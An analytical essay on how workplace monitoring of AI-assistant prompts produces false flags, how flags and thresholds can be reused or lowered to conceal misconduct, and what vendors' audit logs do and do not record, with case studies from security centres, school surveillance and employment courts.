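Most research on overloaded reviewers comes from security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. Their alerts are usually about machines, and a false alert seldom gets anybody into trouble. But deciding which alerts are real is similar enough to reviewing misuse flags that the research is informative.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from a US supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The nine-member security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At two minutes each, reading the alerts from even the quietest day would take 800 hours, so the team could never have read them all, and from 2020 software dealt with some automatically. Only 0.01% of alerts were associated with successful attacks. Despite this volume, four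 of the 11 successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts.

Nearly half of the alerts (49%) were what the researchers call benign triggers. The rule correctly matched the activity it was written to detect, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The trainer's letter is also a benign trigger, because the classifier correctly identified the text as threatening.

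*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven security centres. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. The 99% in the title is one analyst's estimate, and the interviews suggest that most of those alarms were benign triggers, meaning alarms set off by legitimate activity. One customer sold a drop table, a piece of furniture whose name is also a database command for deleting a table. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, and the team couldn't turn the rule off because it also caught real attacks.

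The distinction matters for reducing wrong flags. A better classifier might correctly classify "drop table" as a reference to furniture, but the text alone doesn't show that the trainer was asked to write a threat, so somebody has to supply that information.

Alahmadi and colleagues also found that analysts lose trust in alarms without a usable explanation and may not act on them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, lists the habits analysts develop under a constant stream of poor alerts: suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity and relying too heavily on the tool's scores. The best-known failure is the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target. Its new detection software raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it to headquarters, where nobody acted on it.

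The figures for DLP are weaker and vary widely. In a survey by the vendor Cyberhaven (2026), 300 security leaders estimated that an average of 51% of alerts were false positives, and 65% said their teams were overwhelmed. A count of individual incidents looks worse. *Why Most DLP Alerts Go Uninvestigated* (2026), from the vendor Prophet Security, cites a study by Faiz and colleagues of email alerts at a UK telecoms company, in which 852 of 8,117 incidents were real data loss and about nine in ten were not.

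Vendors of insider-risk software now promote AI as a way to reduce false positives. According to DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year*, a summary of research that DTEX sponsored, 42% of organisations use AI to detect or prevent insider risks, and nearly half of those name fewer false positives as the main benefit. This is the users' opinion of the product, and it doesn't show whether the AI removed wrong flags or only moved them down the review queue.

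### Whether reviewers can judge and explain a flag

A company that relies on human review needs reviewers who can tell a real case from a harmless one and give their reasons. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested both skills in 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre. Each analyst looked at six cases built from the centre's own alarms, decided whether each alarm was true or false, and wrote down why. In one case, the organisation's own scheduled security scan had set off 15 alerts.

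The analysts made the right decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations identified the real cause. Neither experience nor confidence predicted who would explain a case correctly. The study was small and covered only one team, and guessing between two options would be right half the time. Still, an employee who disputes a flag will ask the reviewer for reasons, and a reviewer can't give useful ones without knowing why the decision was right.

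Alert fatigue pushes reviewers towards dismissing flags, while automation bias pushes them towards accepting whatever the software suggests and discounting evidence against it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine experiments that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's crowdworking site for tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job, as they did in all four experiments that didn't find it.

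That is mildly reassuring, since compliance reviewers are doing their own job too. But the strength of the bias also appears to depend on the interface and on whether people have to answer for their decisions, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An analyst who opens an alert marked "Needs attention" and reads a summary of the employee's "top risk factors" sees the case against the employee before reading what the employee wrote. The same analyst may never open an alert marked "Less urgent". How much these labels sway decisions about flagged prompts is still a guess, because the experiments were about other kinds of decisions.

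### The published counts from a school district

School monitoring provides a count of flags together with the customer's own judgement of them, which workplace monitoring almost never does. The school district in Lawrence, Kansas, bought software called Gaggle in 2023 for $162,000 over three years. Gaggle uses AI and human moderators to search students' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, drug use and bullying.

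The alerts overwhelmed staff within weeks. Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports 408 detections after the launch in November 2023, of which 188 became alerts, nine of them in the most urgent category. This was only a handful of alerts a day, a much smaller workload than the invented organisation's, but they arrived at all hours, and some of the mental health staff who received them had no training and didn't know the system was coming. The superintendent apologised and promised to reconfigure it. The district pointed out that its old keyword filter, still running alongside Gaggle, had produced 546,572 detections over the same period.

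*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports later figures, which the Associated Press obtained through a public records request. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents, and school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues. Over 200 were false alarms from homework. Staff called photography students to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their photos. Gaggle had already deleted the photos from the students' accounts, but copies the students had kept showed that the photos were innocent. Another student said the system had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

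A precision of a little over a third is high compared with the earlier examples, perhaps because of the human moderators. District officials say the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If even a few of those assessments are right, many parents would accept a lot of wrong flags. The officials later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. Lurye doesn't report how many real warnings were lost as a result, and the district may not have a figure.

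In the same article, Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, responded to a different case, in which police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a school chat. He said the school had not used Gaggle as intended, which is to find early warning signs before the police need to be involved. He did not address the Lawrence counts. His answer makes the customer responsible for what follows a flag, and a vendor of workplace software could take the same position.

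The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence schools no longer using Gaggle* (2025) reports that the district has since replaced Gaggle with another tool.

The two-thirds figure shouldn't be applied to offices. Schools monitor children largely for signs that a child is in danger, so the right response to a flag is often a conversation with a counsellor. An employer is more likely to look for leaks or broken rules, and its response may be disciplinary. Private companies also don't usually have to answer public records requests, which is partly why comparable counts for employees are scarce. The homework alarms are probably the most relevant to offices, because the students wrote about difficult subjects for a teacher, much as the trainer wrote a threat for her job.

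### Costs to the people flagged

A wrong flag exposes private text even if the reviewer dismisses it immediately. In a year of 250 working days, the invented organisation's reviewers would read about 250,000 harmless prompts at the lower threshold and about 12,500 at the higher one. Some might be requests for help with a sick note or draft complaints about a manager. Replacing names with pseudonyms does little to protect an employee who writes such a complaint, because the text itself identifies her. If a company lawyer's prompt contains confidential legal advice, flagging it may expose that advice to people who were never meant to see it.

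Flagging also gathers the most sensitive material in one place. Vancouver Public Schools in Washington State accidentally gave reporters almost 3,500 unredacted student documents when they asked about its monitoring, according to The Seattle Times and Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. Anyone with the link could read the documents without a password. The texts that triggered alerts included a gay teenager's online diary and a student's online search asking why her boyfriend hit her.

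An employee can remain under suspicion after a flag is dismissed. In Insider Risk Management, the reviewer's notes on a dismissed alert stay in the employee's alert history, where they are meant to help the next reviewer. They may also help the employee if they record that threatening letters are part of her work. Microsoft sets a deletion date for unreviewed alerts and for resolved cases, but lists none for dismissed alerts.

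The software may also go on treating employees as risky after a reviewer clears them. A feature called adaptive protection gives each user a risk level and can restrict what high-risk users do. According to Microsoft's *MC789307* (2024), administrators can choose whether that level expires when a reviewer dismisses the alert. Microsoft also lets customers share risk levels with its security software and show them in data loss prevention (DLP) alerts. If the insurance company left the expiry option off, a colleague on another team could still see the trainer marked as a risk after a reviewer had cleared her.

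People who expect to be flagged may write differently. According to the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, student journalists in Lawrence persuaded the district to exempt their files from Gaggle, arguing that it would discourage critical reporting about staff and administrators. Their argument is plausible, but neither they nor the institute measured how many stories went unwritten. An employee could similarly avoid asking a work assistant about whistleblowing or stress.

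Some people who are flagged may take their questions elsewhere. In Cyberhaven's 2025 report, 60% of respondents said that employees are always trying to bypass their DLP software. This is a vendor's survey of security staff, who may suspect more evasion than there is. But if wrong flags drive people to personal AI accounts, the company can no longer see their prompts, and the misuse it records will fall.

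This burden falls most heavily on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. The evidence is best for security staff and developers, whose scans and test traffic set off alarms in Moosmann and colleagues' cases. Nobody seems to have published comparable counts for doctors, lawyers or content moderators who use AI at work, though a moderator who pastes in abusive posts all day would presumably be flagged more often than the trainer.

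Microsoft offers a partial remedy called detection groups, which lets a customer vary the built-in indicators for different sets of users. The insurance company could use it to raise the event counts for its training department without changing them for anyone else. The trainer would be wrongly flagged less often, but someone who stole her password would also be less likely to be flagged. Someone would also have to remove her from the group when she changed jobs, and the history of SigmaHQ's exclusions suggests that they would probably forget.

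## Flags used for other purposes, and thresholds set to find nothing

Secondary use means using a flag, or the data behind it, for a purpose other than the one the organisation introduced monitoring for. An administrator who can raise the event-count thresholds for the training department can use the same settings to lower them for a department that has annoyed the directors, and she needn't record a reason.

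### How a policy on threats becomes a policy on redundancies

Suppose the insurance company set up its Communication Compliance policy to catch threats in prompts, and told staff so. A year later it plans to close one of its claims offices, and the directors worry that the news will leak. The administrator adds "redundancy", "closure" and "union" as keywords alongside the threat classifier. She limits the policy to that office, raises the review percentage to 100% and makes an HR manager a reviewer, but keeps the policy's name, "Threats in AI prompts". When a claims handler asks the assistant what she would be owed if the office closed, her prompt appears in the HR manager's queue.

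Each change has a plausible justification. Microsoft suggests trying a policy on a small group of users before extending it to everyone. It also suggests checking messages for unauthorised communications about confidential projects, such as reorganisations and changes of leadership. But few people in the claims office know the plan and could leak it. Anyone who has heard a rumour might type "closure", so most of the prompts the new keywords catch would come from worried staff.

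Reviewers can then escalate the prompt to colleagues elsewhere in the organisation. In serious cases they can transfer it to eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for gathering evidence, and the legal team can export it from there for an internal or external investigation. Communication Compliance also keeps a history of the notices and escalations about each user. If the claims handler later disputed her redundancy payment, someone preparing the company's side could find the escalated prompt in that history.

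Insider Risk Management allows something similar through event counts. A policy can cover selected people and have its own thresholds, so the company could set alerts to trigger at four risky prompts a day for the claims office and ten for everyone else. If staff everywhere sent five on a busy day, only the claims office would appear in the queue, and a director reading the monthly totals might conclude that the office had a problem. According to Microsoft, customers can also prioritize certain content, which raises the score for any activity involving it. Microsoft's example is the SharePoint site of a highly confidential project. If the company prioritized the site that holds grievance files, and an employee already covered by the policy downloaded her own file, that download would get a higher score.

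An investigator who already has a particular employee in mind doesn't need a flag. Illingworth (2026) points out in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* that Microsoft copies Copilot prompts and answers into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. A high threshold reduces what reviewers come across by chance, but it gives little protection to someone the company has decided to investigate.

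### Stress as a warning sign

Some of this widening is built into the product. Insider Risk Management can add what Microsoft calls employment stressor events to a person's risk score. These include violent threats, bullying and discrimination, but also emotional outbursts, "failure to take criticism" and an inability to work or communicate with a team. The policy that detects them covers email, Teams, Viva Engage and Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a Copilot prompt can count as well as a message to a colleague.

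The list is broader than the options the administrator sees. She can choose to detect inappropriate content, inappropriate images or risky financial text, each with particular classifiers. None of the options is called "failure to take criticism". If the claims handler told Copilot that her appraisal was unfair, the prompt would probably add nothing to her score unless she worded it abusively. The software may be less intrusive than its description suggests, but it may be worse at finding stress, since many people under strain write politely or stop writing.

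Like other indicators, these events count only after a triggering event, such as a reported leaving date in a policy on data theft by departing staff. If two colleagues sent Copilot the same furious message about their manager and only one of them had resigned, the message would raise only her score. Her anger would then count towards a score that is supposed to measure the risk of data theft.

Microsoft's reason is that counterproductive behaviour at work can precede more serious violations, such as sabotage or leaks, but it gives no figure for how often this happens. A 2005 US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University study of computer sabotage gives the claim some support. The researchers examined 49 incidents and found that a negative event at work had triggered most of them. But they studied only people who had attacked their employers, so they couldn't tell how many others had been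 through a similar event without attacking.

Suppose a company has 10,000 employees, and the stress classifiers flag at least one message from 1,000 of them in a year. Five employees commit sabotage or a serious leak, and four of them are among the 1,000. A flagged employee is then 36 times as likely to be a culprit as an unflagged one (4 in 1,000 against 1 in 9,000). Yet 996 of the 1,000 have done nothing worse than send an angry message. So even if Microsoft's claim is entirely correct, an employer can learn very little about a person from a stress flag.

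Microsoft also includes victims, writing that stressor events can affect the behaviour of risky people, "whether initiators or targets of bad behavior". This may be true, since someone bullied by a manager for months has a motive to retaliate. The options all concern what a person sends, so receiving abuse shouldn't raise anybody's score by itself. But an employee who finally swears back could get the same increase as the colleague who started it. The security team would then see two people with raised scores, where HR might see a complainant and a bully.

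### Score boosters as evidence

The score boosters for earlier violations and priority groups are a reasonable way to decide whom to check first, but they become misleading when someone treats the resulting flags as evidence of conduct. Suppose two employees each send 100 harmless prompts a year that look a little like misuse. The system flags 2% of the first employee's prompts and, because of a booster, 10% of the second's. If a reviewer wrongly upholds one flag in 20, the first employee has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful finding that year (1 − 0.95²), and the second has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A finding against the second employee could then raise that employee's score the next year.

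HR staff who receive only the totals would see ten flags for one person and two for the other, and could easily conclude that the two behaved differently. To compare them fairly, HR staff would need to know which boosters and thresholds applied to each person, or have a reviewer read the prompts without seeing the scores.

### Precedents from email, chat and calendars

The question of who defines the behaviour to look for has already come up with older tools. In February 2024, CNBC reported on Aware, whose software analyses staff messages in services such as Slack and Teams. Aware named Walmart, Delta and Starbucks among its customers. Delta said it used Aware to follow trends, gather feedback and keep legal records. Aware's chief executive, Jeff Schumann, responded to privacy concerns by saying that the analytics product reports on groups and can't identify individuals. A separate product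 can name people for extreme threats or other risky behaviour that the client has defined in advance. Schumann's assurance therefore depends partly on how each client defines that behaviour.

In April 2022, The Intercept reported that Amazon was planning an internal chat application that would filter certain words. According to the leaked documents, the list included "union", "pay raise" and "restrooms". Amazon replied that it had not approved the programme and might never launch it. It also said that it had no plans to screen many of the listed words, and that any screening would cover offensive or harassing language to protect staff. The same kind of filter could protect staff or hinder a union, depending only on its word list.

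The number chosen as a threshold can be just as ambiguous. In 2019, Bloomberg reported that Google employees had objected to a browser extension that reacted when somebody created a calendar event with more than 10 rooms or 100 participants, believing the company wanted early notice of attempts to organise. Google called this false and said the extension was a pop-up reminder meant to discourage people from filling hundreds of colleagues' calendars. A limit of 100 participants would serve either purpose. Outsiders could not judge between the two accounts without knowing whether the extension reported anything, and to whom.

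The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went much further. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the agency had used monitoring software on the computers of five scientists, some of whom had complained that it was approving unsafe medical devices. An inquiry into a suspected leak of confidential information grew into a broader effort against the agency's critics, and the software captured messages to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. FDA officials defended the operation by saying they had monitored only the five people they suspected of leaking. But the objection was mainly to what the agency collected about those people, including the complaints themselves, rather than to how many people it watched.

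At BT's contact centre in Dundee, according to Illingworth, a single report of misuse led the company to review three months of Teams messages. BT dismissed two people for gross misconduct, saying their messages could be taken as inciting violence and hatred against a colleague. An employment tribunal ruled both dismissals unfair, awarded £26,396 and £31,553, and found that the managers had approached the matter "with a completely closed mind". One report was enough to start the review, and no threshold then determined which of the older messages the managers would read.

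In The Hague, an employer dismissed an employee after secretly analysing their login and logout times. Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal* reports that a court set the dismissal aside in July 2026, partly on data protection grounds and partly because absence from the company network doesn't prove that no work was done. Employers could make the same mistake with prompt records, since an employee who sends the assistant three prompts in a week may be idle or may be good enough at the job not to need it.

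### Discipline over prompts

Illingworth wrote on 30 September 2026 that no one had yet shown that an employer had read what an employee typed into an enterprise AI tool and disciplined them for it. Two cases reported since then come close.

The first case also involves an insurance company. 中国之声's *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), a report from China's national radio, describes how Ms Wu, an in-house lawyer in Beijing, uploaded a table of audit findings to an outside AI platform in July 2024 for help with data analysis and slides. Her managers had recommended the tool. A month later the company dismissed her for a serious breach of its rules, arguing that the platform kept users' data and might leak it.

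The court ordered the company to continue Ms Wu's contract and pay her lost wages and bonuses. The company's rules required intent, and she had none. It had never banned outside AI tools or trained staff to use them. It also couldn't show that the table was core confidential information or that any harm had followed, and the court refused to infer a leak from the platform's general practice of keeping data. A DLP flag on a prompt is similar evidence, because it records that sensitive data went into a tool but not whether anyone else saw it. However, Ms Wu used an outside platform, so her case didn't concern discipline over prompts in an enterprise tool.

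In the second case, IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026) reports that a Dutch employer dismissed a consultant on sick leave after finding that he had used ChatGPT to prepare for severance negotiations. The court considered his use of the work laptop blameworthy, but not serious enough for immediate dismissal, and awarded him about £6,500. This would contradict Illingworth only if the employer had provided the ChatGPT account. In any case, the employer found the chats by checking the laptop, which it could have done without any threshold. The case does show that employers can learn things from prompts that an employee would probably not have told them, such as how he planned to negotiate his departure.

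The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that flags aren't used for other purposes. Cases usually become public when an employee fights a dismissal, and people who accept a warning or settle quietly leave no court judgment. An employee may also never learn that a flag led the manager to look more closely, especially if the formal charge concerns something the manager found later, such as a misleading expense claim. Court cases are also slow. The Beijing judgment reached the press more than two years after the dismissal, and many companies have monitored prompts for less time.

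Nobody can estimate from these cases how often employers misuse prompt flags. All five dismissals failed in court, but reporters are more likely to write about an employer who loses, so this may not mean that judges are sceptical of such evidence. The documentation does show that a customer could use a flag in this way with the tools it already has.

### Wider uses that staff may welcome

Some secondary uses protect employees. Suppose the claims handler receives anonymous abuse and asks the company to investigate, and a colleague denies sending it. A flagged prompt in which he asked the assistant to write the abuse would be strong evidence for her, even if the company introduced monitoring to prevent data leaks. Refusing to look at the prompt because it was collected for another purpose would mainly protect him.

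In other cases, the wider use is required. Microsoft gives the example of Rule 3110 from FINRA, the regulator of US securities firms, which requires those firms to supervise communications. A brokerage may also need to look for signs of insider trading, collusion or bribery. A prompt asking for help disguising a tip about a merger would be as relevant to that work as an email containing the tip. Staff at such firms should expect supervision, and if the firm announced this purpose at the start, it isn't secondary.

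So a list of banned purposes wouldn't separate good uses from bad ones very well. In the harassment case, the search followed a specific complaint, and the reviewer could limit the search to one person and one period. The redundancy keywords are used without any allegation and pick up whatever a whole office says about a subject. The BT case falls in between, because there was a report but the company read far beyond it. The law also limits reuse, and those limits differ by country.

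A company that wants to keep using flags in harassment cases could list in advance the kinds of serious wrongdoing that justify reusing a flag, and require someone outside the employee's line of management to approve each reuse. Waiting for approval would delay urgent cases, such as a credible threat of violence, so those would need an exception. The company would also need to monitor how the exception is used, since the redundancy policy also started as a policy about threats.

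### Thresholds set to find nothing

The opposite abuse is harder to notice because it produces no flags. Suppose the insurance company's most profitable sales team uses the assistant to write letters that mislead elderly customers about their cover. Two flags have already reached compliance. If more arrive, the company will have a record that it knew about the letters, and a regulator or a customer's lawyer could ask what it did about them. The head of sales complains that the system is too noisy, and the administrator removes his team from the flagging policy.

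He and his team gain. The compliance manager gets a shorter queue, and the directors can truthfully say they have seen no evidence of misleading letters. The customers lose most, and they don't know the policy exists. Other employees lose too, because a junior clerk who writes one careless letter is still subject to a rule that no longer applies to the people who break it every day.

An administrator can also reduce what gets flagged without removing a team. According to Microsoft, customers can create variants of a built-in indicator that ignore activity involving selected items. A variant might ignore email to a partner firm's domain because staff routinely send files there, but the same setting could hide files that a director sends to his own consultancy. Customers can create up to ten variants of each indicator and 100 in total, so one bad exclusion could go unnoticed among many good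 ones.

A collection policy, which controls what data the software gathers, can remove even more. If it filters out a type of activity on employees' devices, it overrides any insider-risk policy meant to monitor that activity, and nobody can review the data later because the software never collected it. Raising an alert threshold hides an event from the queue but may leave a record that an investigator could still find. Misconfiguring a collection filter, whether by mistake or on purpose, is therefore much more serious.

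The closest precedent is from banking. In February 2018, the US Department of Justice announced criminal charges against U.S. Bancorp over its anti-money-laundering controls. According to prosecutors, the bank had capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software based on how many staff it had to review them. Employees tested transactions just below the thresholds and found that 30% to 80% of those they reviewed should have been reported to the authorities. The bank responded by stopping the tests. It accepted responsibility for the failings and agreed to pay about $600 million in settlements with several agencies. In 2020, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000.

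Banks have a legal duty to look for money laundering, but most employers have no comparable duty to look for misuse in prompts. An employer may decide not to monitor prompts at all, which its staff might welcome. Anyone who asks that employer for its records will learn that there are none. But a company that runs monitoring software and exempts its sales team can mislead a regulator by truthfully saying that it monitors AI use and has found no problem in sales.

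### Telling noise reduction from concealment

Most people who raise a threshold are probably trying to keep up with their work, but the change looks the same in the settings when someone is trying to conceal misuse. In both cases it also benefits privacy, because fewer flags mean that reviewers read fewer private prompts.

Microsoft's own measure of a policy's success can improve even when a higher threshold makes the policy miss real cases. The measure, called policy alert effectiveness, is the number of confirmed alerts divided by the number confirmed or dismissed over the past year, so it is a form of precision. Suppose a policy produces 100 alerts, and reviewers confirm 10 and dismiss the rest. Its effectiveness is 10%. After the administrator raises the threshold, the policy produces six alerts, and reviewers confirm three and dismiss the rest. Its effectiveness is now 50%, but it misses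 seven real cases that it flagged before.

If a policy has generated no alerts, Microsoft's software shows a recommendation to check whether the thresholds suit the organisation and whether the policy covers all the right people. A policy that still produces an occasional alert wouldn't trigger this recommendation. Only people with certain administrative roles can see it, and one of them may have changed the thresholds.

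An administrator can get better evidence by checking what the new setting would miss. For variants, Microsoft suggests running the original indicator and the variant together, comparing what each captures, and relying on the variant alone only once it misses nothing important. An administrator who did this before exempting the sales team would have seen that the variant missed the misleading letters.

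The comparison doesn't require reading everything. If a higher threshold removed 400 flags a month, a reviewer could read 60 of them chosen at random. If none showed misuse, it would be unlikely that more than about 5% of the 400 were real, though that could still mean up to 20 cases a month. That may be acceptable if the misuse is jokes in poor taste, but not if it is letters that cheat customers.

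A company's response to a bad test result is better evidence of its motives than the test itself. Staff at U.S. Bancorp ran the right test, and the bank abandoned it when the result was inconvenient. A company that only wanted to reduce noise would lower the threshold again, hire another reviewer, or record why it accepted the loss and who agreed to it.

It is also suspicious if the person requesting an exemption would be covered by it, or if the request comes soon after a flag about somebody senior. Exempting executives is especially hard to defend as noise reduction when the same software has an option to raise their scores because of the damage they could do. But an exemption for a named group can be honest. The trainer's department, for example, produces real noise for obvious reasons. The company could exempt it from the ordinary threshold, set an end date for the exemption and have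 somebody outside the department read a few of its prompts each month. If the head of sales were really concerned about noise, he could accept the same terms.

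## Whether a threshold can be audited

Suppose an auditor hears that the insurance company removed its sales team from a flagging policy eight months ago. To judge whether the company had a good reason, she needs to know what the settings were that day, who changed them and why, which version of the classifier was running, and which employees the policy covered. She also needs the flags, who read them and what they decided. Current products keep much of this, though not always for eight months, and the reason for a change is usually missing.

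### What the logs keep

According to Microsoft's *Review activities with the Insider Risk Management audit log*, the log records who viewed, added, edited or deleted policies, alerts, cases and settings, and the customer can't switch it off. For custom thresholds it shows both the previous and current amounts, so an auditor could see that somebody raised a daily level from 10 to 40 in March. The description field describes the policy, not the reason for changing it. The log permanently deletes entries after 180 days, so an auditor who looks eight months after a change won't find it there.

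Microsoft keeps log records for 180 days but calculates a policy's alert effectiveness over a year. An auditor could therefore see a figure that improved because someone raised the threshold, but find no record of the change. Microsoft also lets members of the general Insider Risk Management role group export the log, which includes their own actions. There is a separate role group for auditors, but in a small company that gives one person the general role, that person checks her own changes.

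Communication Compliance records outcomes better. Microsoft's *Use Communication Compliance reports and audits* describes a report that lists each message's reviewers, their tags and comments, and the date they resolved it. The report identifies the classifier by name and ID but gives no version or score. A separate export covers every change to a policy, provided the customer has turned on auditing. Only a global administrator or a Communication Compliance administrator can produce that export, so the auditor may have to request it from the person whose changes she is checking. The records go into Microsoft's general audit log. Microsoft says the Premium version of that log keeps them for a year, or optionally for up to ten years.

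A policy can also stop recording without anyone changing it. Each policy stores its matches in a mailbox that holds up to 100 GB or a million messages, and the software stops capturing matches once the mailbox is full. If the invented organisation with 100,000 prompts a day used a policy with empty conditions, the mailbox would fill within ten days. An auditor who saw no new matches after that could wrongly conclude that users were behaving well.

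Microsoft Foundry stores each guardrail as an Azure resource called an "RAI policy". Azure's activity log records who created or updated the policy, and keeps the entry for 90 days unless the customer exports it. A careful company would also keep dated copies of the guardrail itself. Even with those copies, the company couldn't be sure which threshold applied to the trainer's letter, because the assistant's code can name a different guardrail for a single request. Microsoft's sample output gives a severity for each category but not the guardrail's name or a classifier version, so the company would have to record the name in its own logs.

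Microsoft also has a preview feature that checks whether each model deployment meets a minimum level of filtering. Its only effects are "Audit" and "Disabled", so it can report a weak filter but not prevent one. Because it checks deployments, it would presumably miss a weaker guardrail specified in an individual request.

In December 2025 OpenAI began supplying compliance data as immutable log files, including a log of administrators' actions. *OpenAI Compliance Platform Private Preview*, Fivetran's documentation for a tool that copies these logs, gives a 30-day limit on how far back the tool can fetch messages and administrators' actions. It lists log types for messages, sign-ins, apps and coding, but none for misuse flags. The auditor would have to look for those in whatever monitoring tool the company has connected.

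### Anthropic's six years of records

Anthropic's log, the Activity Feed, has by far the longest default retention of the four. *Design your compliance integration* gives it as six years. Logging starts only when the customer first enables the Compliance API. In a standalone developer organisation, an administrator can later switch it off, and the *Compliance API FAQ* warns that nobody can recover activity from while it was off. *Query compliance activities* lists changes to the Compliance API's settings among the logged events, so switching logging off may itself leave a record.

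Anthropic's *Inference hooks* describes a feature that lets Claude Enterprise customers set their own threshold. Before Claude processes a prompt, Anthropic sends the conversation to a server run by the customer or its security vendor, and the server returns "allow" or "deny". The score and the threshold stay on that server, so the feed may hold six years of denials without any record of the threshold that produced them.

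According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, the feed also records changes to the configuration and some requests that went through unchecked. If the customer's server keeps failing, Anthropic stops contacting it and records the time, but doesn't record the individual requests that follow or when checking resumes automatically. If the company lets prompts through during failures, an auditor would know when the unchecked period began, but not when it ended or how many prompts went through. She couldn't even infer the minimum length of that period, because Anthropic gives the earliest recovery as ten minutes on one page and three on another.

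An exemption is also easy to overlook. When an administrator excludes a role from these checks, the feed records it as a change to role permissions. An auditor looking for the sales team's exemption could miss it if she searched only for changes to the hooks.

The feed does not reliably show who read a prompt. Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* warns that a "viewed" event means only that an app loaded a chat, sometimes in the background. If a monitoring tool fetched the chat through the API, the feed identifies the tool's API key, which a whole team may share.

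Anthropic records more about its own staff. Under *Access Transparency*, eligible customers get a record whenever an Anthropic employee views covered content, with the employee's department and a reason code but no name. Events also go into a signed log, still in beta, which Anthropic can add to but can't delete from without detection. The scheme covers Anthropic's developer API but not Claude Enterprise, the product most office staff would use. An employer could still adopt reason codes by requiring administrators to choose one whenever they change a threshold.

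| The auditor needs | Microsoft Purview | Foundry guardrails | OpenAI's compliance logs | Anthropic's Compliance API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The setting on a given day | Old and new insider-risk amounts; edits to Communication Compliance policies | Dated copies, if the customer keeps them | Administrators' actions | Changes to hooks, but not the threshold on the customer's server |
| Who changed it | Yes | Yes, in Azure's activity log | Yes, for administrators' actions | Yes |
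| Why | No | No | Not documented | No |
| Classifier version | No | No | Not documented | No |
| People in scope | Users added to or removed from a policy | No, since guardrails apply to models and agents | Not documented | Changes to roles |
| Flags raised | Yes | Only if the customer stores the results | Not documented | Denials |
| Who read them | Yes | No | Not documented | Sometimes only the key |
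| Outcome | Yes | No | Not documented | No |
| Scores below the threshold | No | Severity levels, if the customer stores them | Not documented | No |
| Retention | 180 days for insider risk; one to ten years for Premium audit records | 90 days for Azure's activity log | 30 days through Fivetran's tool | Six years |

The row on people in scope may not be enough to show who a policy covered on a given day. If a policy covers "everyone in sales" by department, an employee who transfers to marketing drops out of it without any edit to the policy. The auditor would also need the staff directory from that day.

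A customer can fill several of these gaps with little work. CrowdStrike's *Policy Audit Log* describes a log, for a competing AI-monitoring product, that shows a changed policy's old and new values together. A company could get much the same from a script that saves its settings every night. Claude Enterprise customers could have the script read the current settings through Anthropic's *Compliance API*. To record reasons, a company needs only a rule that anyone who changes a threshold must write down why.

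Only the vendor can tell a customer which classifier version was running. Without that information, the customer can only look for signs that the classifier changed. Qiyang (2024), in *Introducing Risks & safety monitoring feature in Azure OpenAI Service*, announced a dashboard that charts the block rate over time and the severity of the content the filter detects. If the share of prompts graded medium severity doubled overnight while the customer's settings and work stayed the same, a new classifier would be a likely explanation.

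### Testing for missed misuse

Even a perfect log of flags would not record the misuse that the classifier missed. Somebody has to read unflagged prompts to find it.

Suppose an auditor reads n randomly chosen unflagged prompts and finds no misuse. If a share m of all unflagged prompts were misuse, the chance of finding none would be (1 − m)ⁿ, or about e^(−mn), which falls to 5% when mn is about 3. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that m is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

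If a sample of 3,000 prompts contains no misuse, the upper bound on missed misuse is 0.1% of prompts, or about 100 cases in 100,000 prompts a day. The invented organisation has only ten cases of misuse a day. If somebody switched off its filter, it would miss all ten, but a random sample of 3,000 prompts would still contain no misuse about 74% of the time.

A bigger sample soon becomes impractical. Reading 3,000 prompts at two minutes each takes 100 hours. To show that the organisation misses no more than four cases a day, the auditor would have to spend 2,500 hours reading 75,000 prompts and find no misuse. The rule also assumes that she recognises all the misuse she reads. If she recognises only 80% of it, the bound for 3,000 prompts rises to 0.125%.

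She can do much better by reading more of the prompts that only just escaped a flag. Suppose that 2,000 of a day's unflagged prompts scored just below the threshold and about 98,000 scored lower. She reads 1,000 from the upper band and 2,000 from the lower one, and finds two cases of misuse, both in the upper band. Two in 3,000 would suggest about 67 missed cases a day, but that is far too many, because she deliberately looked where misuse was likelier. She has to weight each case by the number of prompts it stands for:

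estimated missed cases = Σ (N / n) × m

N is the number of prompts in a band, n the number she read and m the number of those that were misuse. The upper band gives (2,000 / 1,000) × 2 = 4 and the lower band gives 0, so the estimate is four missed cases. If there were four, a simple random sample of 3,000 would have missed all of them about 89% of the time.

Even if reviewers find no misuse in 2,000 prompts from the lower band, the 98,000 could still contain up to about 147 missed cases. The method is good at showing that a threshold is slightly too high, but it often misses misuse that the classifier doesn't recognise at all, such as the request for help with a false expense claim.

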